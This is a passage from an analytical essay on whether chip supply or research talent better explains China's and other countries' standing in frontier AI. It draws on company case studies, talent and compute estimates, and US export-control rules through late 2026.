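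In the excerpts that The Low Down translated, Liang called the shortage of AI talent a phase that training would end in two or three years, which supports the view that chips are the lasting constraint. But he also said that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, which complicates the claim that compute explains everything. He compared such research to a lucky dip that anyone can try. If so, a country short of chips can look for the next big idea almost as well as its rival, and the shortage begins to hurt when it has to test the idea at scale. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek lets its researchers spend about half their time on their own projects, as long as compute is available.

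Liang said that getting high-quality data was mainly a matter of time. American companies had started earlier, Chinese developers had worked on it seriously for only half a year, and neither money nor chips could speed the work up much. But earlier in the same session he said that DeepSeek could not afford as much expert labelling as American companies buy, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. By that account, DeepSeek was short of money for data and was making up for it with the time of some of its most valuable researchers.

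Liang also had reasons to describe the situation this way. He was asking investors for money, much of which would be spent on compute, and a founder whose rivals try to hire his staff will want to call talent replaceable. His remarks are useful evidence of how a well-informed manager sees his own company's bottleneck, but they are not enough to determine how much compute explains China's overall standing in AI.

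### ByteDance: ten times the chips

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and builds its AI models in its Seed team, can be compared with DeepSeek because both are Chinese companies that recruit from the same universities and face the same export controls. One projection for the end of 2026 puts ByteDance's compute at the equivalent of about 350,000 Nvidia B300 chips and DeepSeek's at about 35,000. ByteDance gets much of its compute abroad. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* reports that the company has trained its Doubao models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres.

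Nothing suggests that ByteDance's models are about 11 months ahead of DeepSeek's, as a tenfold advantage in training compute would predict if compute were all that mattered. DeepSeek V4 led the Chinese models in CAISI's tests, and Kimi K3 came from another start-up, Moonshot. ByteDance does stand out in video. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, calls video the one area where a Chinese developer leads.

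The comparison is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it looks. ByteDance uses many of its chips to run AI in its consumer apps, advertising and search, so its advantage in compute for experiments could be much smaller than tenfold. Models released in mid-2026 depended on the chips available in 2025, not on those projected for the end of 2026. The 35,000 projected for DeepSeek may also be too high. Its 20,000 H-series equivalents provide only about as much compute as 8,000 B300s. ChinaTalk mentions that Huawei allocated another 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, but these would add only a few thousand B300-equivalents. If the minutes are right, DeepSeek would have to get most of the 35,000 in the second half of the year.

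DeepSeek has also kept improving its models without making them larger. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) describes a new version of DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, with the same size and design as the April preview. DeepSeek says that after more training in the later stages, the new version beat the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several tests of coding and agent work. Such training also takes compute, but much of the work is building good tasks and ways to check the answers.

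### xAI and Meta: ample chips

Unlike DeepSeek, Elon Musk's company xAI had plenty of chips. Musk founded it in 2023, and in 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months, then doubled it. By February 2025 its Grok 3 had taken first place in a popular ranking based on users' votes, and in July 2025 Grok 4 led several difficult benchmarks. A new company with enough chips could evidently reach the frontier in about two years, though xAI was not short of talent, since its founding team came largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI.

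xAI found it harder to stay at the frontier than to reach it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, at least five times as many as Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models, which are considerably better. At least half of xAI's twelve founders had left by early 2026, when SpaceX bought the company. Gul and, in the leaked text, Liang both count only three frontier companies in the United States. In most rankings, those would be OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not xAI. The case suggests that a company with many chips can reach the frontier quickly, but it is weaker evidence about why xAI then slipped, because the founders' departures and the changes in management and products all happened at around the same time.

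Meta has had ample chips for longer. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company would own 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, well over a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Yet Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed the largest version. Zuckerberg evidently concluded that the problem was people. Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also made researchers offers as large as the one to Matt Deitke.

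A year after Llama 4, the new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark. Meta said its new methods could match a mid-sized version of Llama 4 with less than a tenth of the compute. Because Meta had plenty of chips throughout, the comparison helps show what better researchers can add, although much of the gain would have come anyway. If training becomes six times as efficient each year across the industry, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the new team accounts for a factor of perhaps two. That would still be equivalent to doubling the compute for every training run, which at Meta's scale is worth billions of dollars. At its release, Muse Spark was competitive with the leading models in some areas and behind them in others, including coding.

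Wing notes that by May 2026 Llama had dropped out of the rankings of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. This reflects popularity more than ability, and by then Meta had turned to models it does not release openly.

### Mistral and Moonshot: small teams

The French company Mistral began in 2023 with three founders from DeepMind and Meta. Within months its small team released a model with 7 billion parameters that beat a Meta model almost twice as large. In December 2025 it trained Mistral Large 3, a mixture of experts about as large as DeepSeek's V3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200s. Mistral had more and better hardware than DeepSeek used for V3, and it faces no export controls. Even so, it compared the model mainly with open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, not with the best American ones. By then, good researchers with a few thousand chips could build a respectable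 model but could not approach the frontier.

Moonshot has come closer with Kimi K3, though how far it lags depends on the index. Its earlier K2, from July 2025, was a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters. K2 closely followed the design of DeepSeek's V3, including the compressed attention memory, so Moonshot could skip many of the experiments that DeepSeek had already run. When reporters put the training cost of a later version at $4.6 million, Moonshot said that the figure was not official and that much of the true cost was research and experiments.

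This kind of borrowing may explain more about China's small teams than their size does. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that China's open ecosystem lets its developers innovate close to the frontier despite their limited compute. Most Chinese companies publish their models, so each can build on what the others have learned. A team of 200 at Moonshot or DeepSeek in effect draws on the experiments of dozens of companies, including some with far more chips. Liang, however, reportedly thinks it is wasteful for so many Chinese companies to train foundation models, because they divide the country's resources and mostly do the same thing.

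Chan attributes the start-ups' lack of compute to limited money as well as export controls. Even Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Mistral has a skilled team and can legally buy any chip it can pay for, but it is still far behind.

### The teams that nobody remembers

People discuss DeepSeek because it succeeded. They rarely cite 01.AI or Baichuan as evidence of what small teams can do, though both also had able researchers and limited compute. In 2024 Yu counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models, and Liang predicted that two or three of the six besides DeepSeek would survive. Of those six, 01.AI gave up training the largest models within a year, and Baichuan turned to medicine.

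A single success can be misleading about the odds small companies face. Suppose that 40 small companies each have an independent 5% chance of building a model close to the frontier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 87%. We would then very likely see a success like DeepSeek's, even though a small company fails 19 times out of 20.

But for a country, the 87% may matter more than the 5%, because national standing depends on the best model and other companies can copy a successful design, as Moonshot did. Gul's description of China's changing group of strong companies is consistent with this. A country with many capable teams can tolerate a high rate of failure, provided that each team has enough chips to try. The calculation assumes that the companies' chances are independent, which makes it too optimistic if they are all short of the same chips.

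Failures among companies with plenty of compute are easy to forget too. In 2023 the American start-up Inflection raised $1.3 billion and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. The following year, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. A fair comparison would require a list of every company that tried to build a frontier model, with the number of chips and staff it had at the time and its results. No such list exists, and compiling one would be hard because companies rarely disclose either number.

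DeepSeek became famous for needing few chips, but it began with more of them than any other Chinese start-up.

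## Countries compared by chips, researchers and model quality

Countries are somewhat better evidence than single companies because national totals average out some of the luck. The United States has far more AI chips than China and, by the most recent counts, fewer researchers, and its best models are still ahead. Whether this shows that chips decide a country's standing depends on the size of the gaps in chips, researchers and model quality, and estimates of all three vary widely with how analysts measure them.

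### The gap in chips

In a December 2026 Institute for Progress report, Pilz and Khan estimated that the five largest American developers have on average about ten times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18. They put the overall American advantage over China at about 11 to one counting chips by location and about eight to one counting them by user.

The ratio by user is lower mainly because Chinese developers rent chips abroad. If American companies use about as much compute as there is in the United States, the drop in the ratio from 11 to eight means that foreign chips add roughly three-eighths to the compute Chinese developers have at home. The real figure is probably higher, because American companies also run many chips abroad.

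Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, but their estimate could support either side, since a large gap suggests that the present controls work and a small one suggests that they leak. Their figures are also close to Wang's seven to one and Parrack's nine to one, although all of these estimates may rely on the same data about chip sales.

Cruder measures give different ratios. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites the 2026 Stanford index as showing that the United States has 5,427 data centres, over ten times as many as any other country. That happens to be close to the ratio for chips, but data centres range from rooms of web servers to campuses with 100,000 AI chips. Charts in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, show 33.4 million installed servers of all kinds in the United States and 21.2 million in China, a ratio of only 1.6.

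The ratio for electrical capacity is not much higher. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. They note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Much of this capacity runs ordinary computing, and Huawei's chips do less work than Nvidia's for the same electricity. Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. China seems to have room and power for many more good chips than it can get. If it could buy them freely, the eight-to-one ratio might shrink quickly.

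### The gap in researchers

The best-known count of AI researchers is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo started in 2020. According to the Carnegie Endowment, MacroPolo sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which accepted about 20% of submissions, for the first edition. It then traced where they had studied and where they worked.

Damien Ma, who used to run MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang have made a similar count for Carnegie China. They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 from first degree to current employer, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). The table combines MacroPolo's results with the Carnegie China shares given in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

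| Who is counted | Year | Work in the US | Work in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| MacroPolo, NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| MacroPolo, roughly the top 2% | 2022 | 57% | 12% |
| Carnegie China, NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| Carnegie China, NeurIPS authors | 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The trend is too strong to be an artifact of the method, but the label "elite" needs some care. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022, so its authors were a less exclusive group in 2025. The choice of group also affects the size of the American lead, which in MacroPolo's 2022 figures was far larger among the top 2% than among all authors.

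Part of the shift may be due to American companies publishing less. In 2022 Google employed more of these researchers than any other institution, Stan reports. In 2025 the top three employers were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, none of which is competing to train the best model. The data are also incomplete. Career histories come from what researchers enter on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions, and Ma and Yang could fully trace the careers of only about two-fifths of the authors.

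China generally does better the more broadly AI researchers are defined. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a broad count by the research-data company Digital Science, which finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Narrow definitions probably better capture the researchers who matter for frontier models, but they cover so few people that a handful of moves between companies could change the result.

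Zegart and Johnston looked only at people who had worked on a near-frontier model. Their 2025 study covered 223 people credited on DeepSeek's papers, and their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, while 80 had held an American affiliation at some point. This is good evidence that China can train such people itself, but it doesn't show how many the country has, and the results could differ for a company with different hiring habits.

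The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in 2025 and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own work. Using citation counts to explain DeepSeek's success is therefore partly circular.

The 2026 Stanford index has data on papers, patents and the movement of researchers. MeriTalk reports that the index found the United States has become less able to attract AI talent from abroad. The country could still be gaining researchers, but more slowly than before.

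The safest assumption seems to be that China and the United States have roughly equal numbers of researchers, perhaps with a modest Chinese lead. The Carnegie China shares imply about 1.2 researchers in China for each one in the United States. Nobody has a comparable number for people able to build a frontier model.

### The gap in models since 2023

China has almost caught up with the United States in benchmark scores since 2023, but it is still about as many months behind as it was then.

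| Date | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Scores on major benchmarks | 17.5 to 31.6 points |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, never under 4 |
| January 2024 | Arena rating | 9.3% |
| February 2025 | Arena rating | briefly none |
| March 2026 | Arena rating | 2.7% |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI's nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on two indices | 1 to 11 months |
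| November 2026 | Wang's estimate | 6 to 9 months |

Many news reports repeat the odd figure of 2.7%, which comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Rogelberg (2026) also describes the shrinking gap as one in Arena scores. The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

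But Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing how good the models are. A difference of 39 points means that users are expected to prefer the American model in 1/(1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>), or about 56%, of direct comparisons. The 2.7% can't be meaningfully compared with the figures for May 2023, which are differences in the percentage of test questions that models got right.

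Scores can also converge when the lead in ability has not changed, as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows. Suppose the American model's value of *a*(*C* − *D*), its capability relative to the test's difficulty, is always one unit higher than the Chinese model's. On a test whose difficulty is halfway between the two models, they score 62% and 38%. After both improve by 3.5 units, they score 98% and 95% on the same test. The gap in scores has fallen from 24 points to three, although the American model is still one unit ahead.

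The gap in the number of notable models has narrowed too. A Fudan University summary of the Stanford index gives 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones in 2023, then 40 and 15 in 2024. The latest edition's figures were 50 and 30. MUFG's chart of Epoch AI data shows nearly the same ratio for language models in 2025, with 104 American and 62 Chinese. China's developers are producing more good models relative to America's, which is compatible with a steady lag between the two countries' best models.

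Most experts who estimate China's lag put it at six to nine months. These estimates are less independent of one another than their similarity suggests. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, in an account published by the think tank AEI, put China about seven months behind and presented that as the general view. Seven months is also Epoch AI's average. The researcher Lennart Heim told Time that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." Experts may add what they know about unreleased models or about how reliably a model does long tasks, but outsiders can't check that knowledge.

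In the scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and they may still turn out to be right. But most estimates for 2026 put the gap at more than six months, so the scenario has so far overestimated China.

China leads in one area, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with China's on price and performance. Alibaba's Qwen family had over 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026, according to Luong. American companies keep their best models closed, so China's lead reflects their choice about what to release as well as a difference in ability.

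### Why ten times the chips can mean a lead of months

A tenfold advantage sounds overwhelming, and a lag of eight months does not. The two fit together because the frontier moves so fast. Suppose both countries know the same methods, and that effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor *g* every year. If the leader has *R* times the follower's training compute, the follower is behind by

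12 × ln *R* / ln *g* months

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If training runs stay the same size, *g* is 6. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, close to the historical rate, *g* is 24.

| Ratio of training compute | Lag at *g* = 6 | Lag at *g* = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 15 months | 9 months |
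| 18 | 19 months | 11 months |

The rows for 6, 10 and 18 cover the range that Pilz and Khan give for the largest developers. The 3.5 comes from Parrack, who uses it for the advantage of one leading American laboratory over a Chinese counterpart. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, large errors in the ratio have a limited effect. Tripling the ratio from 6 to 18 adds only four months in the last column.

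The choice of *g* has a much larger effect on what we conclude about researchers. If *g* is 24, a tenfold advantage in chips predicts a lag of nine months, which is about what analysts observe, so chips would explain the whole gap. If *g* is 6, the same advantage predicts a lag of 15 months. An actual lag of eight months would then correspond to an advantage of only 3.3 times, so Chinese developers must be making up a factor of three in some other way. Good researchers could explain this, but so could distillation.

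Anthropic's relatively small training runs in 2026 are a reason to doubt that *g* is still 24. If training runs at the frontier have stopped growing quickly, *g* should be closer to 6, but that figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got 20 times a year from the LLaMA 3.1 models alone. At that rate, with no growth in training compute, a tenfold ratio corresponds to nine months.

The conversion also treats the ratio of compute stocks as the ratio of training run sizes. A Chinese developer with a tenth of a rival's chips can train an equally large model by giving it a larger share of those chips or more time. It would then fall behind because it could run fewer experiments, which the formula doesn't cover. The formula also omits methods that the leader keeps secret, which would lengthen the lag whatever the ratio.

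### One large project or many companies

A country's compute counts for less when it is split among many companies. By a rough calculation, if five companies each have a fifth of the compute and know the same methods, and *g* is 24, their best model would be about six months behind what a single project could build. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research effort, as Parrack's figures roughly imply, five companies that all repeat the same work would also advance at only about 45% of the pace of a pooled project.

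This argument is usually made about China because it has many developers, but Pilz and Khan's central estimates suggest that compute is slightly more concentrated in the United States. If the American advantage is ten to one among the top five developers and eight to one overall, the American top five's share of national compute is about 1.25 times that of the Chinese top five. The interval is wide, from 6 to 18, so compute could instead be more concentrated in China.

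China could in principle gain a lot from pooling its compute. Suppose the five largest American developers use 60% of their country's compute. If the United States has eight times as much compute as China, each of the five has on average about as much as all of China. A Chinese project that used every chip in the country would then match the average of those five, and the nine-month lag expected from a tenfold ratio would disappear. But the project would leave no chips for China's customers, its other researchers or the military.

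Pooling a smaller share of compute for research would have less effect. Parrack considers a case in which China puts half of its compute into research and the United States matches that amount. With his nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in the economy.

Pooling has drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. China's chips come from several makers and sit in different places, including data centres abroad that belong to foreign companies, and one training run can't easily use them all. A single project can also commit all the chips to a bad choice. A planner who had given everything to ByteDance because it had more chips would have passed over DeepSeek. Chinese developers already avoid some duplication by publishing their methods. For running finished models, it hardly matters whether one company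 or many own the chips.

### Countries with chips but few researchers

The United States and China both have plenty of researchers, so comparing them can't show what a country can achieve with chips alone. Countries with many chips but few researchers, or the reverse, should be a better test.

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to joining the leading AI countries through spending. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. It was among the best downloadable models at the time, though weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens of text took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3.

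V3 was a much better model than Falcon, but it came out more than a year later. At sixfold a year, methods would have improved about ninefold over those 15 months, which probably explains most of the difference. Later events are more revealing. Others adopted DeepSeek's methods, while the Emirates' K2 Think, released in September 2025, was built on a model from Alibaba. Even Falcon doesn't fully isolate the effect of having chips without researchers, because a rich country can hire people as well as rent chips, and some of Falcon's main contributors worked for LightOn, a French company.

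Saudi Arabia started later. Its state-owned company Humain offers ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that includes several built on Meta's Llama 2. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each import the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is more hardware than DeepSeek reportedly had in 2026. Humain has also agreed to host a large data centre for xAI, so Saudi researchers won't necessarily use the chips installed in the country.

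Malaysia is the clearest example of the difference between hosting chips and using them. Its southern state of Johor has become one of Asia's largest data-centre sites, and its major customers include American and Chinese companies. The conglomerate YTL launched the best-known Malaysian model, ILMU, in 2025, and it specialises in Malay.

None of the three countries has built a model near the frontier. Foreign companies use many of the chips in these countries, so this does not show that chips are useless without researchers. If compute is counted by who uses it, Malaysia has little, and the Gulf states have had large amounts for too short a time to judge. Hosting data centres may still be valuable, though it gives a country a different kind of standing from having the best model. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape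 the global balance of power. A host can also tax data centres or bargain over access to them.

### Countries with researchers but few chips

British researchers help build frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and many of the people behind Google's Gemini models work there. They use Google's chips, and Gemini counts as an American model. British researchers were evidently able to work on frontier models once they had an American company's compute and money.

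Without Google's chips, Britain has achieved much less than DeepMind. MUFG's chart lists two notable language models from the United Kingdom in 2025. The country's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, but scientists in every field share them. The comparison with DeepMind doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because Google also gave DeepMind capital, data and products with billions of users.

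Canada has more influence on the science of AI than the standing of its companies would suggest. It was home to much of the research that led to today's AI, and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal trained many of the field's leading researchers. The main Canadian developer, Cohere, promotes its models as needing few chips. Its Command A, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two chips. Cohere sells to businesses that want a cheap model on their own machines, and it has not tried to match the largest American training runs.

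India has many engineers but has only recently begun to acquire AI chips for them. The government gave the start-up Sarvam access to 4,096 H100s, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch. DeepSeek had trained V3 on two thousand chips, so Sarvam had a respectable amount of hardware for a first attempt. Its model is strong in Indian languages but does not rival the best Chinese models. Many of the most experienced Indian researchers work in California, so a count of researchers born or educated in India would overstate how many work there.

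France, whose researchers founded Mistral, has done better than Canada or India at producing general-purpose models, but Mistral's models have also stayed well behind China's best. The results from the four countries show that good researchers with only a few thousand chips can build useful models, but not that they can reach the frontier.

South Korea has a more even mix of compute and researchers. It has KAIST and two of the world's three big makers of the memory used in AI chips, and Nvidia committed in October 2025 to supply its government and companies with more than 260,000 processors. It ranks third in MUFG's chart, with nine notable language models in 2025, against six for Europe excluding Britain. That would fit the idea that compute and researchers are complements. But most of the Nvidia chips could not have arrived in time for those models, and a country can produce nine notable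 models without any of them being close to the best.

### Why countries cannot settle the question

With only two countries near the frontier, very different accounts fit the evidence equally well. Let *a* be the number of months that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth, and *b* the number of months that a tenfold advantage in researchers is worth. The United States has ten times the compute, China has 1.2 times the researchers, and the American lead is about eight months. If nothing else matters,

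*a* − 0.08*b* = 8

The United States would lead by eight months if compute were worth eight months and researchers nothing, but also if compute were worth 9.6 months and researchers 20, which would make researchers matter twice as much as compute. Because the two countries have such similar numbers of researchers, comparing them gives almost no information about how much researchers matter. The comparison is better evidence that compute matters, provided that the lead doesn't come from capital, data or other differences between the countries.

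Between 2022 and 2025, the ratio of top researchers in the United States to those in China halved, by Carnegie China's count, but China's lag did not shrink to match. If the compute ratio stayed the same, an extra researcher must have added very little. If the American advantage in compute doubled, the two changes cancelled out and *a* is about equal to *b*. Both accounts remain possible, because no one has a reliable series for the compute ratio since 2022 and a new NeurIPS author may need years to become able to lead the training of a large model.

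Adding more countries to the comparison is of limited help in separating the effects of chips and researchers, because countries with many chips tend to have many researchers. Wealthy countries can afford both, and researchers also move to where the chips are. In Carnegie China's data, Europe kept 60% of its own top talent, while the United States kept 89%.

Statisticians call correlation between inputs collinearity. In a regression with two inputs whose correlation is *r*, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) times what it would be if the inputs were unrelated. At an illustrative correlation of 0.9, the variance is about five times as large, so fifteen countries would give about as much information on each input's effect as three countries with unrelated inputs. Countries that have much more of one input than the other are useful because they lower the correlation,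 but they are also the ones where counts of chips by location and researchers by origin are most misleading.

Outcomes are also hard to compare, because most countries have never had a model close to the frontier. They all get nearly the same result in any ranking of best models, however many chips and researchers they have. An analyst could count notable models instead, but the number a country produces may depend on different things from the quality of its best one.

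A regression would also attribute each country's results entirely to that country. K2 Think would count as an Emirati achievement, although Alibaba's researchers designed the model it started from and most of the training ran on Alibaba's chips.

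## What happened when countries lost access to chips or researchers

Comparing countries can't settle whether chips or researchers matter more, because countries differ in so many other ways. We could learn more from a single country that suddenly lost access to one of them. Economists call it a natural experiment when an outside event, such as a foreign government's new rule, changes one thing while everything else stays roughly the same. The United States has restricted China's access to chips several times since 2022. More recently, it has become harder for foreign researchers to enter the United States.

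To learn from a country's loss of chips or researchers, we need to know how much it lost and how well its models would have done without the loss. Suppose a rule bars a country from 60% of the chips it would have used. Its companies rent half of the lost amount abroad and smuggle in another third, so the country loses only 10% of its compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold a year, losing 60% would put the country's best model about 3.5 months further behind, but losing 10% would put it only 12 days further behind. Someone who knew about the rule but not the rental and smuggling would conclude that chips hardly matter.

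Stockpiles delay the effect of losing access to chips. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that four Chinese companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $1 billion of them for delivery that year, because they feared tighter controls. The controls came two months later. Models also take months to develop, so a chip that fails to arrive in January mostly affects models released in the autumn or later.

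Even a large loss of compute could be hard to detect. Halving a country's compute relative to its rival's should lengthen its lag by 2.6 months if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, or by 4.6 months if it grows sixfold. The uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index is equivalent to nearly four months of progress.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls that has come in fits and starts. These were the main steps:

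| Date | US action | Change in the compute Chinese developers could use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the A100 and H100 | Small, because Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 instead, which calculate as fast but have slower links |
| October 2023 | Bars the A800 and H800 as well | Large for new purchases, because the replacement, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's processing speed |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Restricts sales of advanced memory and foreign factories' work for Chinese chip designers | Slower growth in China's own chip supply |
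| January to May 2025 | Issues a worldwide licensing system, then decides not to enforce it | Almost none |
| April to summer 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, then agrees to grant them | Legal sales stop for a few months |
| January 2026 | Begins to consider licences for the H200 case by case | Possible legal access to a chip almost seven times as fast as the H20 |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale | Little so far, but possibly very large from February 2027 |

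DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, so that rule was a weak test of what happens without chips. The October 2023 rule cut legal purchases much more, but Chinese companies still had other sources. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power China rents overseas at the equivalent of another million H100s in 2026.

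If both figures are right and don't overlap, smuggling and rental gave Chinese developers about 800,000 B300-equivalents, five times the highest estimate of Huawei's production for 2026. The controls have so far restricted what Chinese companies can buy far more than what they can use.

Beijing has also limited China's chip supply. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s in, just as Washington was preparing to allow them. Rhodium Group describes a Chinese policy of doing without American chips to encourage self-reliance. So we could not attribute the whole shortfall to American rules, even if we knew exactly how many H200s had reached China.

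### The rule against overseas rental

On 15 November 2026 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS 2026). The rule took effect four days later. It requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

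The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use for a chip's speed. An H100 has about 15,800 of these units, so the limit is about 760 H100s in a single data centre or in several that work as one. The 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning would fall below the limit, but the 2,048 it used for V3 would not. With 760 chips, training V3 would have taken about five months instead of less than two. Chinese companies could still rent smaller numbers of chips in many unconnected data centres, which would be more useful for serving customers than for one large training run.

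The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, and makes it harder for foreign factories to produce chips for unapproved designers. The Commerce Department later put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier under investigation for giving Chinese customers access to American chips, on its list of restricted companies.

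Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that those that carry on without one could face "future export restrictions". That may persuade operators that need more chips to apply, but it is a weaker threat to those that already have enough.

This could be the best natural experiment of the series, because nobody can stockpile rented computing time. It also affects some Chinese developers more than others. If compute is the main constraint, companies that train in South-East Asia, as ByteDance reportedly does, should lose ground in 2027 to Chinese rivals that train at home. Both groups recruit from the same universities and face the same crackdown on distillation, so comparing them would remove some of the usual confounders. The comparison would fail if the companies that lost rented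 chips outbid the others for chips in China.

### What has happened so far

The most visible sign of a shortage was DeepSeek's limits on chat use. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) dates the first complaints to Sunday 15 November. Some users could no longer continue long conversations that had been inactive for a week, and others reached a daily limit in less than two hours. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* adds that DeepSeek cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters.

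The November rule can't have caused these limits, because it was not yet in force. Rising demand is a better explanation. *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026) reports that weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November. Almost any company would struggle if demand grew that fast. OpenAI temporarily limited image generation after a surge in use in March 2025, even though it can legally buy every chip it can pay for.

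DeepSeek was not obviously short of money. According to 冀, it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, though that money could have put few new chips into operation by November. The limits didn't apply to paying developers, and app users had no way to pay for more, so DeepSeek evidently saved compute where it would lose no revenue. This is evidence of a shortage of inference compute, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's researchers ran fewer experiments. Rationing free users may even have preserved compute for those experiments.

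Chinese executives have said more directly that research is losing out. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI put a lot of compute into next-generation research while his own team used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. Liang reportedly told DeepSeek's investors much the same about compute. All three have an interest in getting more chips, but their accounts fit the theory. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between customers and experiments, and it loses money immediately if it neglects customers.

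The models themselves show no clear effect yet. CAISI's estimate of the lag in spring 2026 is only a month longer than Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025, and the two groups measure it differently. An increase of a month or two would be within the margin of error.

### Forecasts of a wider gap

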